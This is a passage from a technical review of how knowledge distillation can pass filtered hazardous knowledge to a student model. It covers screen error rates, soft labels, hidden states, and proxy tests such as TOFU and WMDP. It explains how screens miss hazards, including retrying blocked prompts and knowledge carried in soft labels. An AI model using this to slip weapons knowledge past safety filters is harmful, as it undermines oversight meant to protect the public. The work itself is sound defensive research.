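Screening reduced the hazardous share of the student's training samples from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200,000. It also removed 1% of the harmless data, and fewer than 1% of all the removed samples were hazardous.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table below shows this effect if the screen's scores for harmless and hazardous samples follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the middle row matches the example.

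| False-positive rate | Recall | Hazardous samples missed | Harmless samples discarded | Hazardous share of removed samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 60% | 400 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 189 | 10,000 | 7.5% |
| 1% | 95% | 50 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 99% | 10 | 500,000 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 99.6% | 4 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Reducing misses from 50 to 10 means losing another 400,000 harmless samples. The bottom rows probably undercount misses. Real screens work poorly on some kinds of text, such as a language or style missing from their training data, and hazardous samples of that kind can score as low as harmless ones, so no reasonable threshold would catch them.

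Published scores can obscure these problems because hazards usually make up a far larger share of test sets than of real data. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a classifier for requests to design toxins, with a precision of 99.5% and a recall of 98.9%. The test used 631 hazardous prompts and 300 benign ones, so the precision figure implies about three false alarms, or 1% of the benign prompts. If the error rates stayed the same but only 1 in 10,000 prompts were hazardous, precision would fall to about 1%.

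Spot checks are unlikely to reveal the misses either. In the example, a reviewer who read 10,000 of the samples that passed would have about a 5% chance of finding a hazardous one. To estimate recall, a developer has to plant known hazardous examples in the data and count how many the screen catches. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted examples resemble what the teacher writes.

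### When a teacher writes the text

A developer has more control over what a teacher writes than over what appears on the web, and choosing the prompts helps most. If leaving subjects such as virology out of the prompts cut the share of hazardous answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the same screen would miss 5 hazardous samples instead of 50, though it would still discard about 100,000 harmless ones.

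Discarded samples also matter less, because the teacher can write more. Replacing the harmless samples lost at a 10% false-positive rate requires generating about 11% more text, which many developers could accept in order to miss fewer hazardous samples. The replacements may not restore the lost variety, however, since false positives cluster in subjects close to the hazard. In Glarou and Jaggi's one-billion-parameter model, document-level filtering of medical content barely changed performance on general questions but noticeably hurt performance in biology.

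Resampling the same prompt after a blocked answer can let more hazardous answers through. Suppose 1,000 prompts draw a hazardous answer every time, and the screen has an independent 95% chance of catching each answer. One attempt per prompt lets 50 hazardous answers through. If the developer retries each blocked prompt up to three times, about 185 get through, and with unlimited retries all 1,000 do. It's safer to drop a blocked prompt and write a new one on another subject.

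The developer can also screen the prompt and the answer together. An answer such as "two hours at 37 degrees" looks harmless on its own, but the prompt may show what it is for. If the teacher also supplies its reasoning, the developer can screen that with them.

But a teacher rewrites what it has learned, so a keyword list built from research papers will miss an explanation in everyday words. A rule that requires two listed terms is also more likely to miss a three-sentence answer than a full paper. A research paper may have one useful paragraph in twenty, but a teacher can collect the useful paragraphs of several papers on one page, so each missed sample may teach the student more than a missed web page would. If the 50 missed samples average 500 tokens, they contain 25,000 tokens, a quarter of what Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed to catch up on medical papers. The comparison is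 loose, because their model trained on those papers alone, while a distilled student would see the 50 samples among nearly ten million others.

No published study appears to have measured a hazard screen's recall on text from a teacher that has the hazardous knowledge. The nearest evidence comes from the test set for O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist. Of its 10,809 proxy documents, 7,338 were research papers that a small language model had rewritten as lecture transcripts, exams or articles. The blocklist missed only about 190 documents across the whole set, so it must have caught at least 97% of the rewritten ones. This is encouraging, but the model was given each paper to rewrite and probably kept most of the technical terms, so plain-language answers that a teacher writes from memory would be harder to catch.

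Tang and colleagues measured what got past a screen on text written by students rather than teachers. Their word lists removed about a quarter of the continuations by students that were acquiring a preference for an animal. A larger model then read a sample of the remaining continuations and found a reference to the animal in 0.29% of them, compared with 0.09% for control students. The screen worked well, but laboratory methods are harder to catch with word lists because they can be described in many more ways than an animal can be named.

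Results for images are less reassuring. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on collections, some of them synthetic, from which a safety filter had removed every image it judged unsafe. The resulting models still had an unsafe-image rate of 16.6%. A stricter filter discarded another 14.7% of the training images but lowered the rate only to 13.6%. A model can combine harmless parts into an unsafe picture, and individually harmless text samples might likewise add up to something hazardous. But drawing an unsafe picture takes no precise technical knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about screening for weapons knowledge.

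Even a direct test on teacher text would need careful scoring. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite their proxy papers with false technical details, hoping that training on these versions would make it harder to teach their filtered models the knowledge that had been removed. Instead, the training often raised the models' scores on the proxy questions. The researchers suspect that the text's resemblance to biology writing helped the models exploit cues in the questions. A student's score can therefore rise even when its teacher's text contains few correct facts, so the control student's teacher would have to write in the same style.

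## What does a soft label convey that sampled text does not?

A text screen can act only on the tokens the teacher wrote, but a soft label also contains the probabilities of tokens the teacher could have written. Without a screen, text and soft labels still pull the student toward the same target.

### The same target, with more noise

At a fixed prefix $c$, the teacher writes token $v$ with probability $p(v \mid c)$, and the student's loss on that token is $-\log q(v \mid c)$. Averaging over everything the teacher might write gives

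$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[-\log q(v\mid c)\big] = -\sum_v p(v\mid c)\log q(v\mid c) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where $H(p)$ is the teacher's entropy. The middle expression is the cross-entropy that soft-label distillation minimises at temperature 1. The expected loss on sampled tokens therefore equals the forward KL plus a constant, and the two losses have the same expected gradient.

The result extends from single tokens to whole responses. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) proves that the forward KL summed over the prefixes of teacher-written text equals the forward KL between the teacher's and student's distributions over entire responses. According to *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), ordinary training on sampled responses minimises the same quantity, up to a constant. The equality holds only when the teacher wrote the prefixes, so it doesn't cover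 soft labels that a teacher computes on web pages. It also requires sampling at temperature 1, and it becomes somewhat inexact if the training code divides each response's loss by its length.

Sampled text gives the student a noisier training signal than soft labels do. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes sampled tokens as a Monte Carlo approximation to the soft-label loss, meaning an estimate from random draws. In the Canberra example, the soft-label gradient on Canberra's logit is 0.02 − 0.64 = −0.62 every time. With sampled text, it is −0.98 when the teacher writes "Canberra" and +0.02 when it writes anything else, which averages to −0.62. The noise affects rare words most. If the teacher gives a word a 2% probability, there is a 13% chance that 100 samples from the same prefix won't contain it. A training set seldom repeats a long prefix, so the student usually has to average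 over similar prefixes instead.

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, calculated how much sampling noise can slow a student's learning. Their student works like a lookup table, with a separate entry for each of $|S|$ inputs and no generalisation between them. With $|A|$ possible labels and $n$ samples, its worst-case error shrinks as $\sqrt{|S||A|/n}$ when it is trained only on sampled labels, and as $|S|/n$ when it is trained on full soft labels. Ignoring constants, these formulas imply that with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, the size in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the student needs about 1.5 million times as many samples to reach a worst-case error of 0.1 without soft labels. Real teachers are far from this worst case because they put most of their probability on a few tokens. If the teacher is almost certain at every input, sampled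 labels work about as well as soft ones.

Some model providers return the probability of each written token along with the text. These probabilities can also speed up learning, but Zhao and Zhu found a problem with the obvious way to use them, which is to weight each token's loss by its probability. A student trained this way ends up matching the square of the teacher's distribution, rescaled to add up to one. This would nearly eliminate most rare words. In the example, Canberra would rise from 0.64 to 0.86, while "purple" would drop from about 1% to 0.03%.

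A developer can also reduce the noise by drawing several tokens at each position. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) store a random sample of the teacher's distribution instead of its top K tokens. They prove that random sampling preserves the expected gradient, whereas top-K truncation gives a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution. The extra draws pose the same kind of problem for a hazard screen as soft labels do, because most of them never appear in the text.

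Enough sampled text conveys the same information as soft labels, but learning from it may take far more computation. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) point out in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that even very simple language models can express noisy parity. Suppose a model writes a string of random bits, then a final bit that records whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones. One time in ten, it flips the final bit. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can find the subset from samples alone. But a soft label gives the probability that the final bit is one as either 90% or 10%, which reveals its value before any flip, so ordinary linear algebra can find the subset. Whether hazardous knowledge ever has this structure is unknown.

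### A secret word at two per cent

The equality no longer holds once the teacher's text is screened. Suppose a teacher knows about a secret sealing compound called quillane (an invented word, treated here as a single token), and the screen deletes every text that contains the word. After the harmless prefix "The workshop seals its jars with", the teacher assigns quillane a 2% probability.

If the teacher writes 10,000 texts that start this way, about 200 name quillane and the screen deletes them. The word never follows the prefix in the remaining 9,800, so training on those texts pushes the student's probability for it toward zero. But if the teacher also supplies soft labels for those texts, each label still gives quillane a probability of 2%. Together, the labels give the word as much weight as 196 occurrences, nearly as many as the screen removed.

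An imperfect screen lets some of the word through in text as well. If $k(c,v)$ is the share of texts continuing $c$ with $v$ that pass the screen, the student's target becomes

$$p_{\text{kept}}(v \mid c) = \frac{p(v \mid c)\,k(c,v)}{\sum_w p(w \mid c)\,k(c,w)}$$

| Next word | Teacher | Text, perfect screen | Text, screen with 95% recall | Soft labels on the kept text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wax | 60% | 61.2% | 61.2% | 60% |
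| cork | 25% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25% |
| clay | 13% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13% |
| quillane | 2% | 0% | 0.1% | 2% |

In text distillation, a better screen lowers the student's target probability for "quillane", but it does not change the soft labels. A student that matches the soft labels will write "quillane" about once in 50 attempts, so anyone who samples it repeatedly will come across the name.

The usual settings don't remove the word either. Raising the temperature to 2 increases quillane's share to 8%. Top-K truncation can remove it only if K is below 50, because at most 49 other tokens can have a probability of 2% or higher. The developer could delete the entry from the soft labels, but only after recognising it as hazardous.

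### What follows the secret word

The name alone is of little use to anyone who wants to make quillane. They also need its ingredients, and soft labels on the kept text reveal much less about those than about the name. The teacher computes a soft label only at prefixes that occur in the training text. Its knowledge of the ingredients shows up after prefixes such as "The workshop seals its jars with quillane, made from", and the screen has deleted every text that contains one. The soft labels therefore show how likely the teacher finds each possible next token in the kept text, but not what it would write after a token the text didn't use. Zhao and Zhu's lookup-table student is an exact case of this limit, since it matches the teacher perfectly at every input it has seen and gives arbitrary answers elsewhere.

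With a real vocabulary, a soft label may not convey even the whole name. A tokeniser would probably split a rare word like "quillane" into pieces, such as "qu", "ill" and "ane". The soft label after "with" would then give 2% to "qu", and the student would learn nothing about the next piece unless some kept text continues with a harmless word that starts with the same token. Many technical terms are rare enough to be split this way.

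Hazardous knowledge can get around the limit in two ways that don't depend on how the student generalises. First, a prefix can refer to the secret without naming it, as in "The workshop's own sealing compound melts at". A word-based screen would keep that text, and the soft label at the end of the prefix may contain the true temperature even when the teacher wrote something vague. Second, the screen can miss a text that describes quillane openly. In text distillation, the student then learns from one version of the recipe, including any mistakes. With soft labels, it gets the teacher's alternatives at every step, so if the teacher happened to write a wrong quantity to which it gave a 10% probability, the soft label may show the right one at 90%. Each miss can therefore pass on more hazardous knowledge in soft-label distillation.

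Neural networks also use the same weights for every prefix, so training on one prefix changes their predictions on others. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) showed that a language model's outputs on different prompts are closely related. Its continuation of one prompt can be approximated by combining its outputs on unrelated prompts. However, the method used to find the right combination also relied on the model's outputs on the target prompt, which a student trained on screened text would not have.

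*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from image recognition. Student models trained only on images of noise, matching extra teacher outputs unrelated to the digits 0 to 9. They could then classify handwritten digits at better than chance, provided that their output layers were compatible with the teacher's. The prefix argument therefore describes what soft labels convey directly, but it can't guarantee what a student does or doesn't learn from them.

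### Recovering labels the student never saw

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether soft labels for some items reveal what a teacher has memorised about others. They gave each input a random label and trained a teacher until it had memorised the whole set. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for part of the set and tested it on the rest. Because no pattern connected the inputs to their labels, a student trained on ordinary labels could only guess at the rest, so any score above chance had to come from the teacher's soft labels.

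In the simplest demonstration, the inputs were points on a plane with three possible labels, and the students trained on 60% of the points. Students trained on ordinary labels classified about 30% of the held-out points correctly, while those trained on soft labels classified about 50% correctly. With 20 possible labels the gap was much larger, at 6% for ordinary labels and 66% for soft labels.

#### Why it works in a linear model

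For the simplest type of network, a short calculation explains the result. Take a linear classifier with two classes and $d$ weights. Its logit for an input $x$ is $z = w \cdot x$, so each input that comes with its logit gives the student one linear equation in the $d$ unknown weights. If the teacher memorised $n$ items and the student sees a fraction $\rho$ of them, the student can solve for all the weights once

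$$\rho n \ge d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{n}{d} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}$$

Beyond the identifiability threshold, the student copies the teacher exactly, including the held-out labels. A linear teacher can memorise up to about $2d$ random labels, so there is a range in which the teacher memorises every label and the student can recover them all.

For example, with 1,600 weights and 2,400 memorised items, a student that sees 80% of the items has 1,920 equations for 1,600 unknowns, so it can work out the other 480 labels without seeing them. In the experiment with 1,600 weights and the same 80% share, the threshold came at a ratio of about 1.26 memorised items per weight, close to the predicted 1.25. Below the threshold, the student can recover only part of the weights, but this still raised its held-out accuracy above chance when the memorised set and the share it saw were large enough.

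The range widens as the number of classes grows. Each soft label gives one equation per class, so the number of items needed to identify the teacher stays about the same, while the number the teacher can memorise grows almost in proportion to the number of classes. Language models have very many classes, one for each token, but they are not linear.

The results were more complicated for networks with a hidden layer. Behrens and Zdeborová trained some with 500 hidden units and 100 classes. When the teacher had memorised 25,000 items, the student's accuracy on held-out items rose steadily with the share of items it was trained on. When the teacher had memorised 100,000, the student at first fit even its own training labels poorly as its share grew, and then its accuracy on both the training and the held-out items jumped to 100%. The researchers infer that such a student can either memorise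 the soft labels, which leaks a little information about the held-out items, or reproduce the teacher's whole function, which leaks all of it.

#### Memorised sums and the role of temperature

Behrens and Zdeborová tested patterned data using addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to zero at 113 as hours do on a clock. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Such a network memorises its training sums quickly and learns the general rule only much later, so stopping training early produces a teacher that has memorised answers but not learned the rule.

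At a temperature of 10, students of an early-stopped teacher did better on held-out sums that the teacher had memorised than on sums outside its training data. With a large enough share of the soft labels, they got every held-out memorised sum right. On sums outside the teacher's training data, they only matched its poor accuracy, even after training five times as long. The soft labels had passed on the memorised answers and kept the students from learning the underlying rule. When a teacher had learned the rule, its soft labels passed that on too, and its students needed less data at this temperature than at low ones.

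At a temperature of 0.1, the soft labels were almost identical to ordinary labels, and the teacher no longer made any difference. Some students trained at this temperature found the rule for themselves and outperformed their teacher. A very high temperature also removes the signal, because it makes all the probabilities nearly equal. Between these extremes, raising the temperature shifts the student from learning the labels to copying the teacher. Temperature matters so much here because a teacher that has memorised a label gives it nearly all the probability. The information about other items lies in tiny differences among the probabilities of the remaining classes, and it would take an enormous number of samples at temperature 1 to reveal them.

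Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, report the opposite effect of temperature. They trained more than 4,000 models on images, audio and text and measured how closely students agreed with their teachers, compared with control models. Transfer was often marginal, and raising the temperature reduced it. The results may conflict because their students also trained on the correct labels, and the loss they give lacks the $T^2$ factor, so a higher temperature shrinks the teacher's share of the gradient. Behrens and Zdeborová's students trained only on the teacher's labels. When Mason-Williams and colleagues did find substantial transfer, it favored the teacher's mistakes, which fits the idea that soft labels carry a teacher's peculiarities along with its general skill.

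#### Removing a class from the training set

One of Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments closely resembles a hazard screen. They removed every item of one class from the student's training set but left that class's entry in the soft labels of the other items. The student still classified held-out items of the missing class with high accuracy. When they kept the items but set that class's entry to zero in the soft labels of items from all other classes, accuracy on the class collapsed. The information about that class was mostly in the soft labels of items from other classes, just as quillane's 2% is in the soft labels of texts about wax.

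The smallest values in a soft label also mattered. Setting just the lowest of the 100 values in each label to zero seriously harmed a student that would otherwise have copied the teacher, and zeroing more values increased the harm. The researchers therefore suspect that top-K distillation may block this type of recovery. It wouldn't protect the secret word itself, which is likely to be among the top K.

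#### GPT-2 and larger models

The last test used GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The inputs were 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. The researchers replaced next-token prediction with a classifier, trained a teacher to memorise the set, and gave students its soft labels at a temperature of 20.

| Share of the set the student saw | Accuracy on held-out sequences |
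|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |
| Random guessing | 0.1% |

These are large effects, although no student recovered the teacher completely. (The preprint has "XX%" where the teacher's own accuracy should be, so it isn't clear how close they came.)

These experiments differ considerably from distilling a large model that knows about weapons. The teacher and students had the same architecture, and all started from a pretrained GPT-2. The students saw soft labels for a large share of one small, uniform dataset, whereas a student trained on screened text would see soft labels mostly for unrelated subjects. Each memorised item was a single label, while a laboratory procedure takes many correct tokens in a row. The teachers also had little else to store in their weights. Behrens and Zdeborová say it is unclear how far their thresholds apply to deeper networks. Their work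 shows that removing an item from the student's training set doesn't by itself prevent the student from picking up the teacher's memory of it, but it doesn't estimate how much a large model would leak.

### How much a token, a soft label and a hidden state can hold

The size of each signal in bits sets an upper limit on how much information it can carry. A token from a vocabulary of 151,936 carries at most $\log_2 151{,}936 = 17.2$ bits, and usually far fewer, because most tokens are predictable. In the Canberra example, the average is 1.4 bits. A soft label over the same vocabulary is a list of 151,936 numbers, which takes up 2.4 million bits at 16 bits per number.

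Most of that is redundant. A language model computes its logits by multiplying the last hidden state $h$, a list of $D$ numbers, by a fixed output matrix $W$ with one row per token. As *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains, a table of logits for any number of prefixes therefore has rank at most $D$, so $D$ numbers per prefix are enough to reconstruct it. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) had already treated this constraint as a limit on what a model can express. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) puts $D$ at about 4,600 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. At 16 bits each, those numbers still have more than four thousand times the capacity of one token.

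The same structure lets anyone who has the full probabilities and knows $W$ work backward to the hidden state. The softmax divides every entry by the same total, which cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h$$

Here $w_i$ is the row of $W$ for token $i$. Each log-ratio gives one linear equation in $h$, so $D$ independent log-ratios determine $h$. Suppose the hidden state in the Canberra example has two numbers, and the rows of $W$ are (2, 0) for Canberra, (1, 1) for Sydney and (0, 0) for "purple". The log-ratio of Canberra to "purple" is 4, which gives $2h_1 = 4$. The log-ratio of Sydney to "purple" is 3, which gives $h_1 + h_2 = 3$, so the hidden state must be (2, 1).

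In real models, rounding and nearly identical rows of $W$ make the recovery less exact, so full logits only nearly determine the state. Nazir and colleagues used 100 more tokens than the minimum to avoid this problem. Without $W$, an observer can still recover the state up to an unknown linear transformation. A top-32 soft label, by contrast, gives only 31 equations for thousands of unknowns.

So matching a teacher's last hidden state should add little information beyond matching its full logits. Both contain much more information than the text does. Nazir and colleagues demonstrated this by training a model to reconstruct hidden prompts from another model's outputs. For Llama 2 Chat, a method that used only written outputs recovered 21% of the prompts exactly. Probabilities from one position gave 24%, and probabilities from 64 positions gave 51%. However, the recovered information was in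 the prompt, and knowledge stored in a teacher's weights may be harder to extract.

The equations for a whole language model are not linear, as they were for the linear classifier, and nobody has a practical way to solve them. Having as many equations as weights is therefore not enough. A teacher with 7 billion weights and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers would supply that many after about 1.7 million tokens, far fewer than most distillation runs use. Golowich and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can learn a language model from its logits if a low-rank approximation fits them well enough, but the fit they measured in a real one-billion-parameter model improves far too slowly with rank to meet that condition. Borkar and colleagues' test of verbatim passages also showed that ordinary distillation falls well short of a full copy.

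Earlier layers can hold more information than the last one. The last hidden state is used only to predict the next token, so training doesn't reward the model for keeping anything else there. Activations in earlier layers also affect predictions at later positions, through attention. The increase from 24% to 51% in the prompt experiment is consistent with this, since parts of the prompt affected the probabilities only later in the response. After "The workshop seals its jars with", a middle layer might already represent what quillane is made of, while the soft label shows only its name. A student that matched that layer could then learn something about the recipe from a prefix that gave the screen no grounds for removal. This won't be true of every layer. The very first layers may contain little beyond the words themselves, because a teacher retrieves facts from its weights as it processes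 the text.

There is very little direct evidence on whether this happens. *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data* (Behrens, 2025), a workshop paper on the same random-label problem, trained some students on similarity scores, which measure how alike the teacher's internal representations of two inputs are. Those students also did better than chance on memorised items they had never seen. But similarity scores only summarise activations, and the networks were small and fully connected. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained some students to match a teacher's intermediate activations, but measured general agreement with the teacher, not recovery of knowledge that a filter had removed. The case that hidden-state distillation leaks the most therefore rests mainly on what activations could contain.

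## How can leakage be measured without using real hazards?

Researchers measure leakage with a proxy domain, which is harmless or fictional knowledge that stands in for the hazardous kind. Measuring it directly would mean training a teacher on weapons instructions, distilling it, and testing the student on those instructions. Few researchers could do this safely, and *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that publishing the test would help attackers.

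A good proxy for hazardous knowledge meets three requirements. The student can get the knowledge only from the teacher, it can't work out the answers from what it already knows, and a program can mark its answers right or wrong. Every proxy in use falls short on at least one of these requirements.

| Proxy | Could the student learn it elsewhere? | Could it infer the answers? | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
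| Invented people | Unlikely while the set is new | Sometimes | Loose, if answers are whole sentences |
| Dual-use exam questions | Yes | Often, from the options | Exact |
| A separable skill | Only through stray training data | Partly, for arithmetic | Exact for sums, indirect for a language |
| Planted strings | No | Almost never | Exact, for verbatim recall only |
| Benchmark answers | Yes | Yes | Exact |

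### Invented people

To study unlearning, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, try to make it forget some, and compare it with a reference model trained only on the others. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses that reference model to approximate perfect forgetting. The control student in a leakage experiment has the same role.

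When GPT-4 invented 50 authors for a first draft, it gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980, very often 1975, and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "tides". Anyone who knew these patterns could guess some of the answers. Maini and colleagues therefore specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in the prompt, and took title words from real books. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) warns that information may still leak into the set because GPT-4 wrote it.

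In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 400 questions about 20 authors to measure how much a model can answer without having seen the facts. A model trained on all 200 authors revealed the target information in 98.25% of its answers, compared with 23.75% for the reference model, which had never trained on those 20. When they rephrased the questions to leave out names and other identifying details, the figures fell to 15.6% and 3.6%.

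This is partly because the reference model had learned what TOFU authors are generally like. One question was how an author's home city of Baku inspired him. The reference model mentioned the city's rich history and diverse culture, which is close to the official answer and easy to guess from the question. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, apparently counted some like this, although its instructions excluded anything inferable from the question. In a distillation experiment, a student that scored 24% on such questions might have learned nothing about these authors from its teacher.

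Word-overlap scores have a similar problem. Maini and colleagues used ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order. Two models scored 0.36 and 0.44 before any training on TOFU, probably because the answers repeat much of the question. A better question set would ask for short answers drawn at random. If each author's father has one of 1,000 equally likely jobs, a guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

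Testing with invented people also makes screening look easier than it is. TOFU's questions give the fictional author's full name, so a list of 200 names would catch most of the relevant training pairs.

### Questions close to the hazard

WMDP, the source of the biology test in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments, is much closer to real weapons knowledge. Li and colleagues describe a version with 4,157 multiple-choice questions written by experts on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 in the public release. The questions cover precursors, neighbours or components of hazardous knowledge, and the experts removed any they considered sensitive.

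Li and colleagues used 122 of the sensitive biology questions to check whether the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Both before and after unlearning, two models were about as accurate on these questions as on the public ones. This is useful evidence that the proxy works, though with only 122 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points.

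WMDP questions concern real science, so a student may know the answers from its own pretraining. It may also guess them from cues in the options. The three models that O'Brien and colleagues used to find guessable questions scored between 50% and 55% from the options alone. Dropping the 405 questions that all three got right may also have removed some that test real knowledge. On those 405 questions, the unfiltered model scored 73% and the strongly filtered one 49%, a wider gap than on the remaining questions (43% against 35%). If the removed questions tested only skill at reading options, filtering biology documents shouldn't have lowered the score so much.

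A student's score can also rise because distillation has made it better at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 harmless multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, so lack of practice with the format didn't explain the filtered model's lower score. The same check would be useful for distilled students.

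### Separable skills

Researchers can test a skill such as a language or multiplication on new cases, which a student can't answer by reciting a memorised sentence. It's also easy to train a teacher without the skill. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean and another on English alone. In a parallel experiment, they kept addition and subtraction in the training data but left out multiplication and division.

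These skills are easier to separate from other knowledge than most hazardous knowledge is. A rule that removes Korean script would screen out nearly all Korean, while dangerous biology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology. Korean made up half of the first model's training text, whereas hazardous documents are a tiny fraction of a real corpus. Arithmetic has a different problem, because a student that can add could in principle infer multiplication through repeated addition. The researchers measured Korean by how well a model predicted Korean text, and that score can improve before the model can write anything useful in the language.

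### Planted strings

A canary is a distinctive string that researchers plant in the training data and later try to get the model to reproduce. Nobody could guess the string, so a match is strong evidence that the model was exposed to it. Random noise can work the same way. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) plants noise and computes a test statistic for each model. The statistic follows a standard normal distribution for any model that was never exposed to the noise and averages above zero for models trained on it. Researchers can therefore calculate the false-alarm rate (5% for values above 1.64) without training a control model.

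Canaries can miss knowledge because they test for exact wording, which distillation transmits poorly. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) describes a possible example. Given the first 60% of each problem in a mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, which suggests that it had trained on them. Two Qwen2.5-Math models fine-tuned on a stronger model's outputs showed almost no such recall. They may still benefit from earlier training on the problems, but the paper doesn't establish that they do.

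Canary results are especially hard to interpret for reasoning models, which write intermediate text called a reasoning trace before their final answer. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) taught a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model about 60 invented writers, each with a canary phrase. They then trained the model to forget the writers, applying the unlearning loss only to its final answers. When prompted with the first six words of each phrase, the model produced the whole phrase in 60% of final answers and 83% of traces. This 23-point gap does not necessarily mean that the weights hold hidden knowledge that a test of answers alone would miss.

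To check this reading, they left the weights unchanged and replaced the model's trace with a short sentence that didn't contain the phrase. The share of correct answers fell from 60% to 37%, a change as large as the gap. When they repeated the training with another random seed, the gap was 18 points, but replacing the trace raised the share of correct answers from 68% to 100%. So the same weights can score very differently depending on the text before the answer, and the direction of the effect can change between training runs.

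With a second model, the gap was minus 92 points. Most of its responses lacked the marker that ends the trace, so the scoring software treated all the text in them as the final answer. Treating that text as the trace instead would have given plus 92. A matched control student doesn't remove this problem if one student omits the marker more often than the other.

Li, Fan and Zhuang recommend testing with both a fixed trace and the model's own, and scoring the known phrase token by token. In their first model, the correct next token was still the most probable at least 90% of the time with every replacement trace. They don't treat this as proof of memory, because they had supplied the first six words and hadn't run the same test with mismatched authors.

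### Benchmark answers

Existing benchmarks already have questions and agreed answers, but a higher score can have different causes. When Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the training set included questions they later used to test the student, so any gain could come from memorised answers. In their ARC-Challenge experiment, the training and test questions were separate, so a gain had to come from broader knowledge or skill.

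The control shows why comparing a student with its own earlier score isn't enough. Training on number sequences from a teacher that hadn't seen GPQA raised one student's score by 2.0 points, more than half of the 3.5-point gain from a teacher that had seen it.

Students can also learn benchmark answers from other data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that the training data for the Soofi S model included paraphrased GPQA questions. The model's score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, with no jump when the contaminated data was added, so the training curve did not reveal the contamination.

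### A design that isolates the teacher's contribution

Invented facts are probably the best starting point because researchers control who has seen them. A sound experiment would have these steps:

1. Make two teachers from the same base model. Teach both about the same invented people in the same style, but with different facts, so that an author's father is a judge for one teacher and a baker for the other. Their students then have the same opportunity to guess, and each can serve as the other's control.
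2. For each mode of distillation, train one student from each teacher, starting from identical weights. To imitate a developer with a filtered model, pretrain the student separately from the teacher, since shared starting weights may make transfer easier.
3. Give all students the same prompts, number of training tokens and number of updates. The text and soft-label students can train on exactly the same text. Report the teacher's computation separately, because some modes need more of it.
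4. Train each pair with and without a screen. Screening shrinks the training set, so remove the same number of samples at random from the unscreened version.
5. Score each student on its most probable answers and on repeated random samples, using direct and indirect questions.
6. Run a relearning test on each student, using some of the facts.

With $S$ for a student's score on one teacher's facts, leakage is

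$$L = S_{\text{that teacher's student}} - S_{\text{other teacher's student}}$$

Suppose the first student scores 45% without a screen and 27% with one, while the second scores 20% both times. Leakage falls from 25 points to 7, so the screen stops 72% of it. Looking only at the first student's scores would suggest a reduction of just 40%.

Sampling in step 5 matters because greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, misses any answer that the model ranks second. *Leak@k* (2025) tested an unlearned model on 400 TOFU questions, and 81% of them looked safe under greedy decoding. When the researchers sampled answers to the questions that had looked safe, 10.7% of the samples revealed the information. Someone who asked each question ten times could therefore get up to 68% of the supposedly safe answers, depending on how evenly the leaks are spread across questions.

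Researchers can also directly compare the probabilities a model assigns to correct and false answers. Maini and colleagues' truth ratio divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a paraphrased correct answer, after adjusting for length. A low ratio shows that the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the false ones, even if it writes something else.

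For step 6, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each model at several learning rates and reported the highest score, because a single low learning rate can understate how much knowledge a model has. If the facts are independent, researchers can make the test more sensitive by fine-tuning on half of them and testing the other half, which the student can't deduce from the first. If the student's score on the untrained half rises more than the control's, that knowledge was probably already in the student.

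### How many questions does a five-point difference need?

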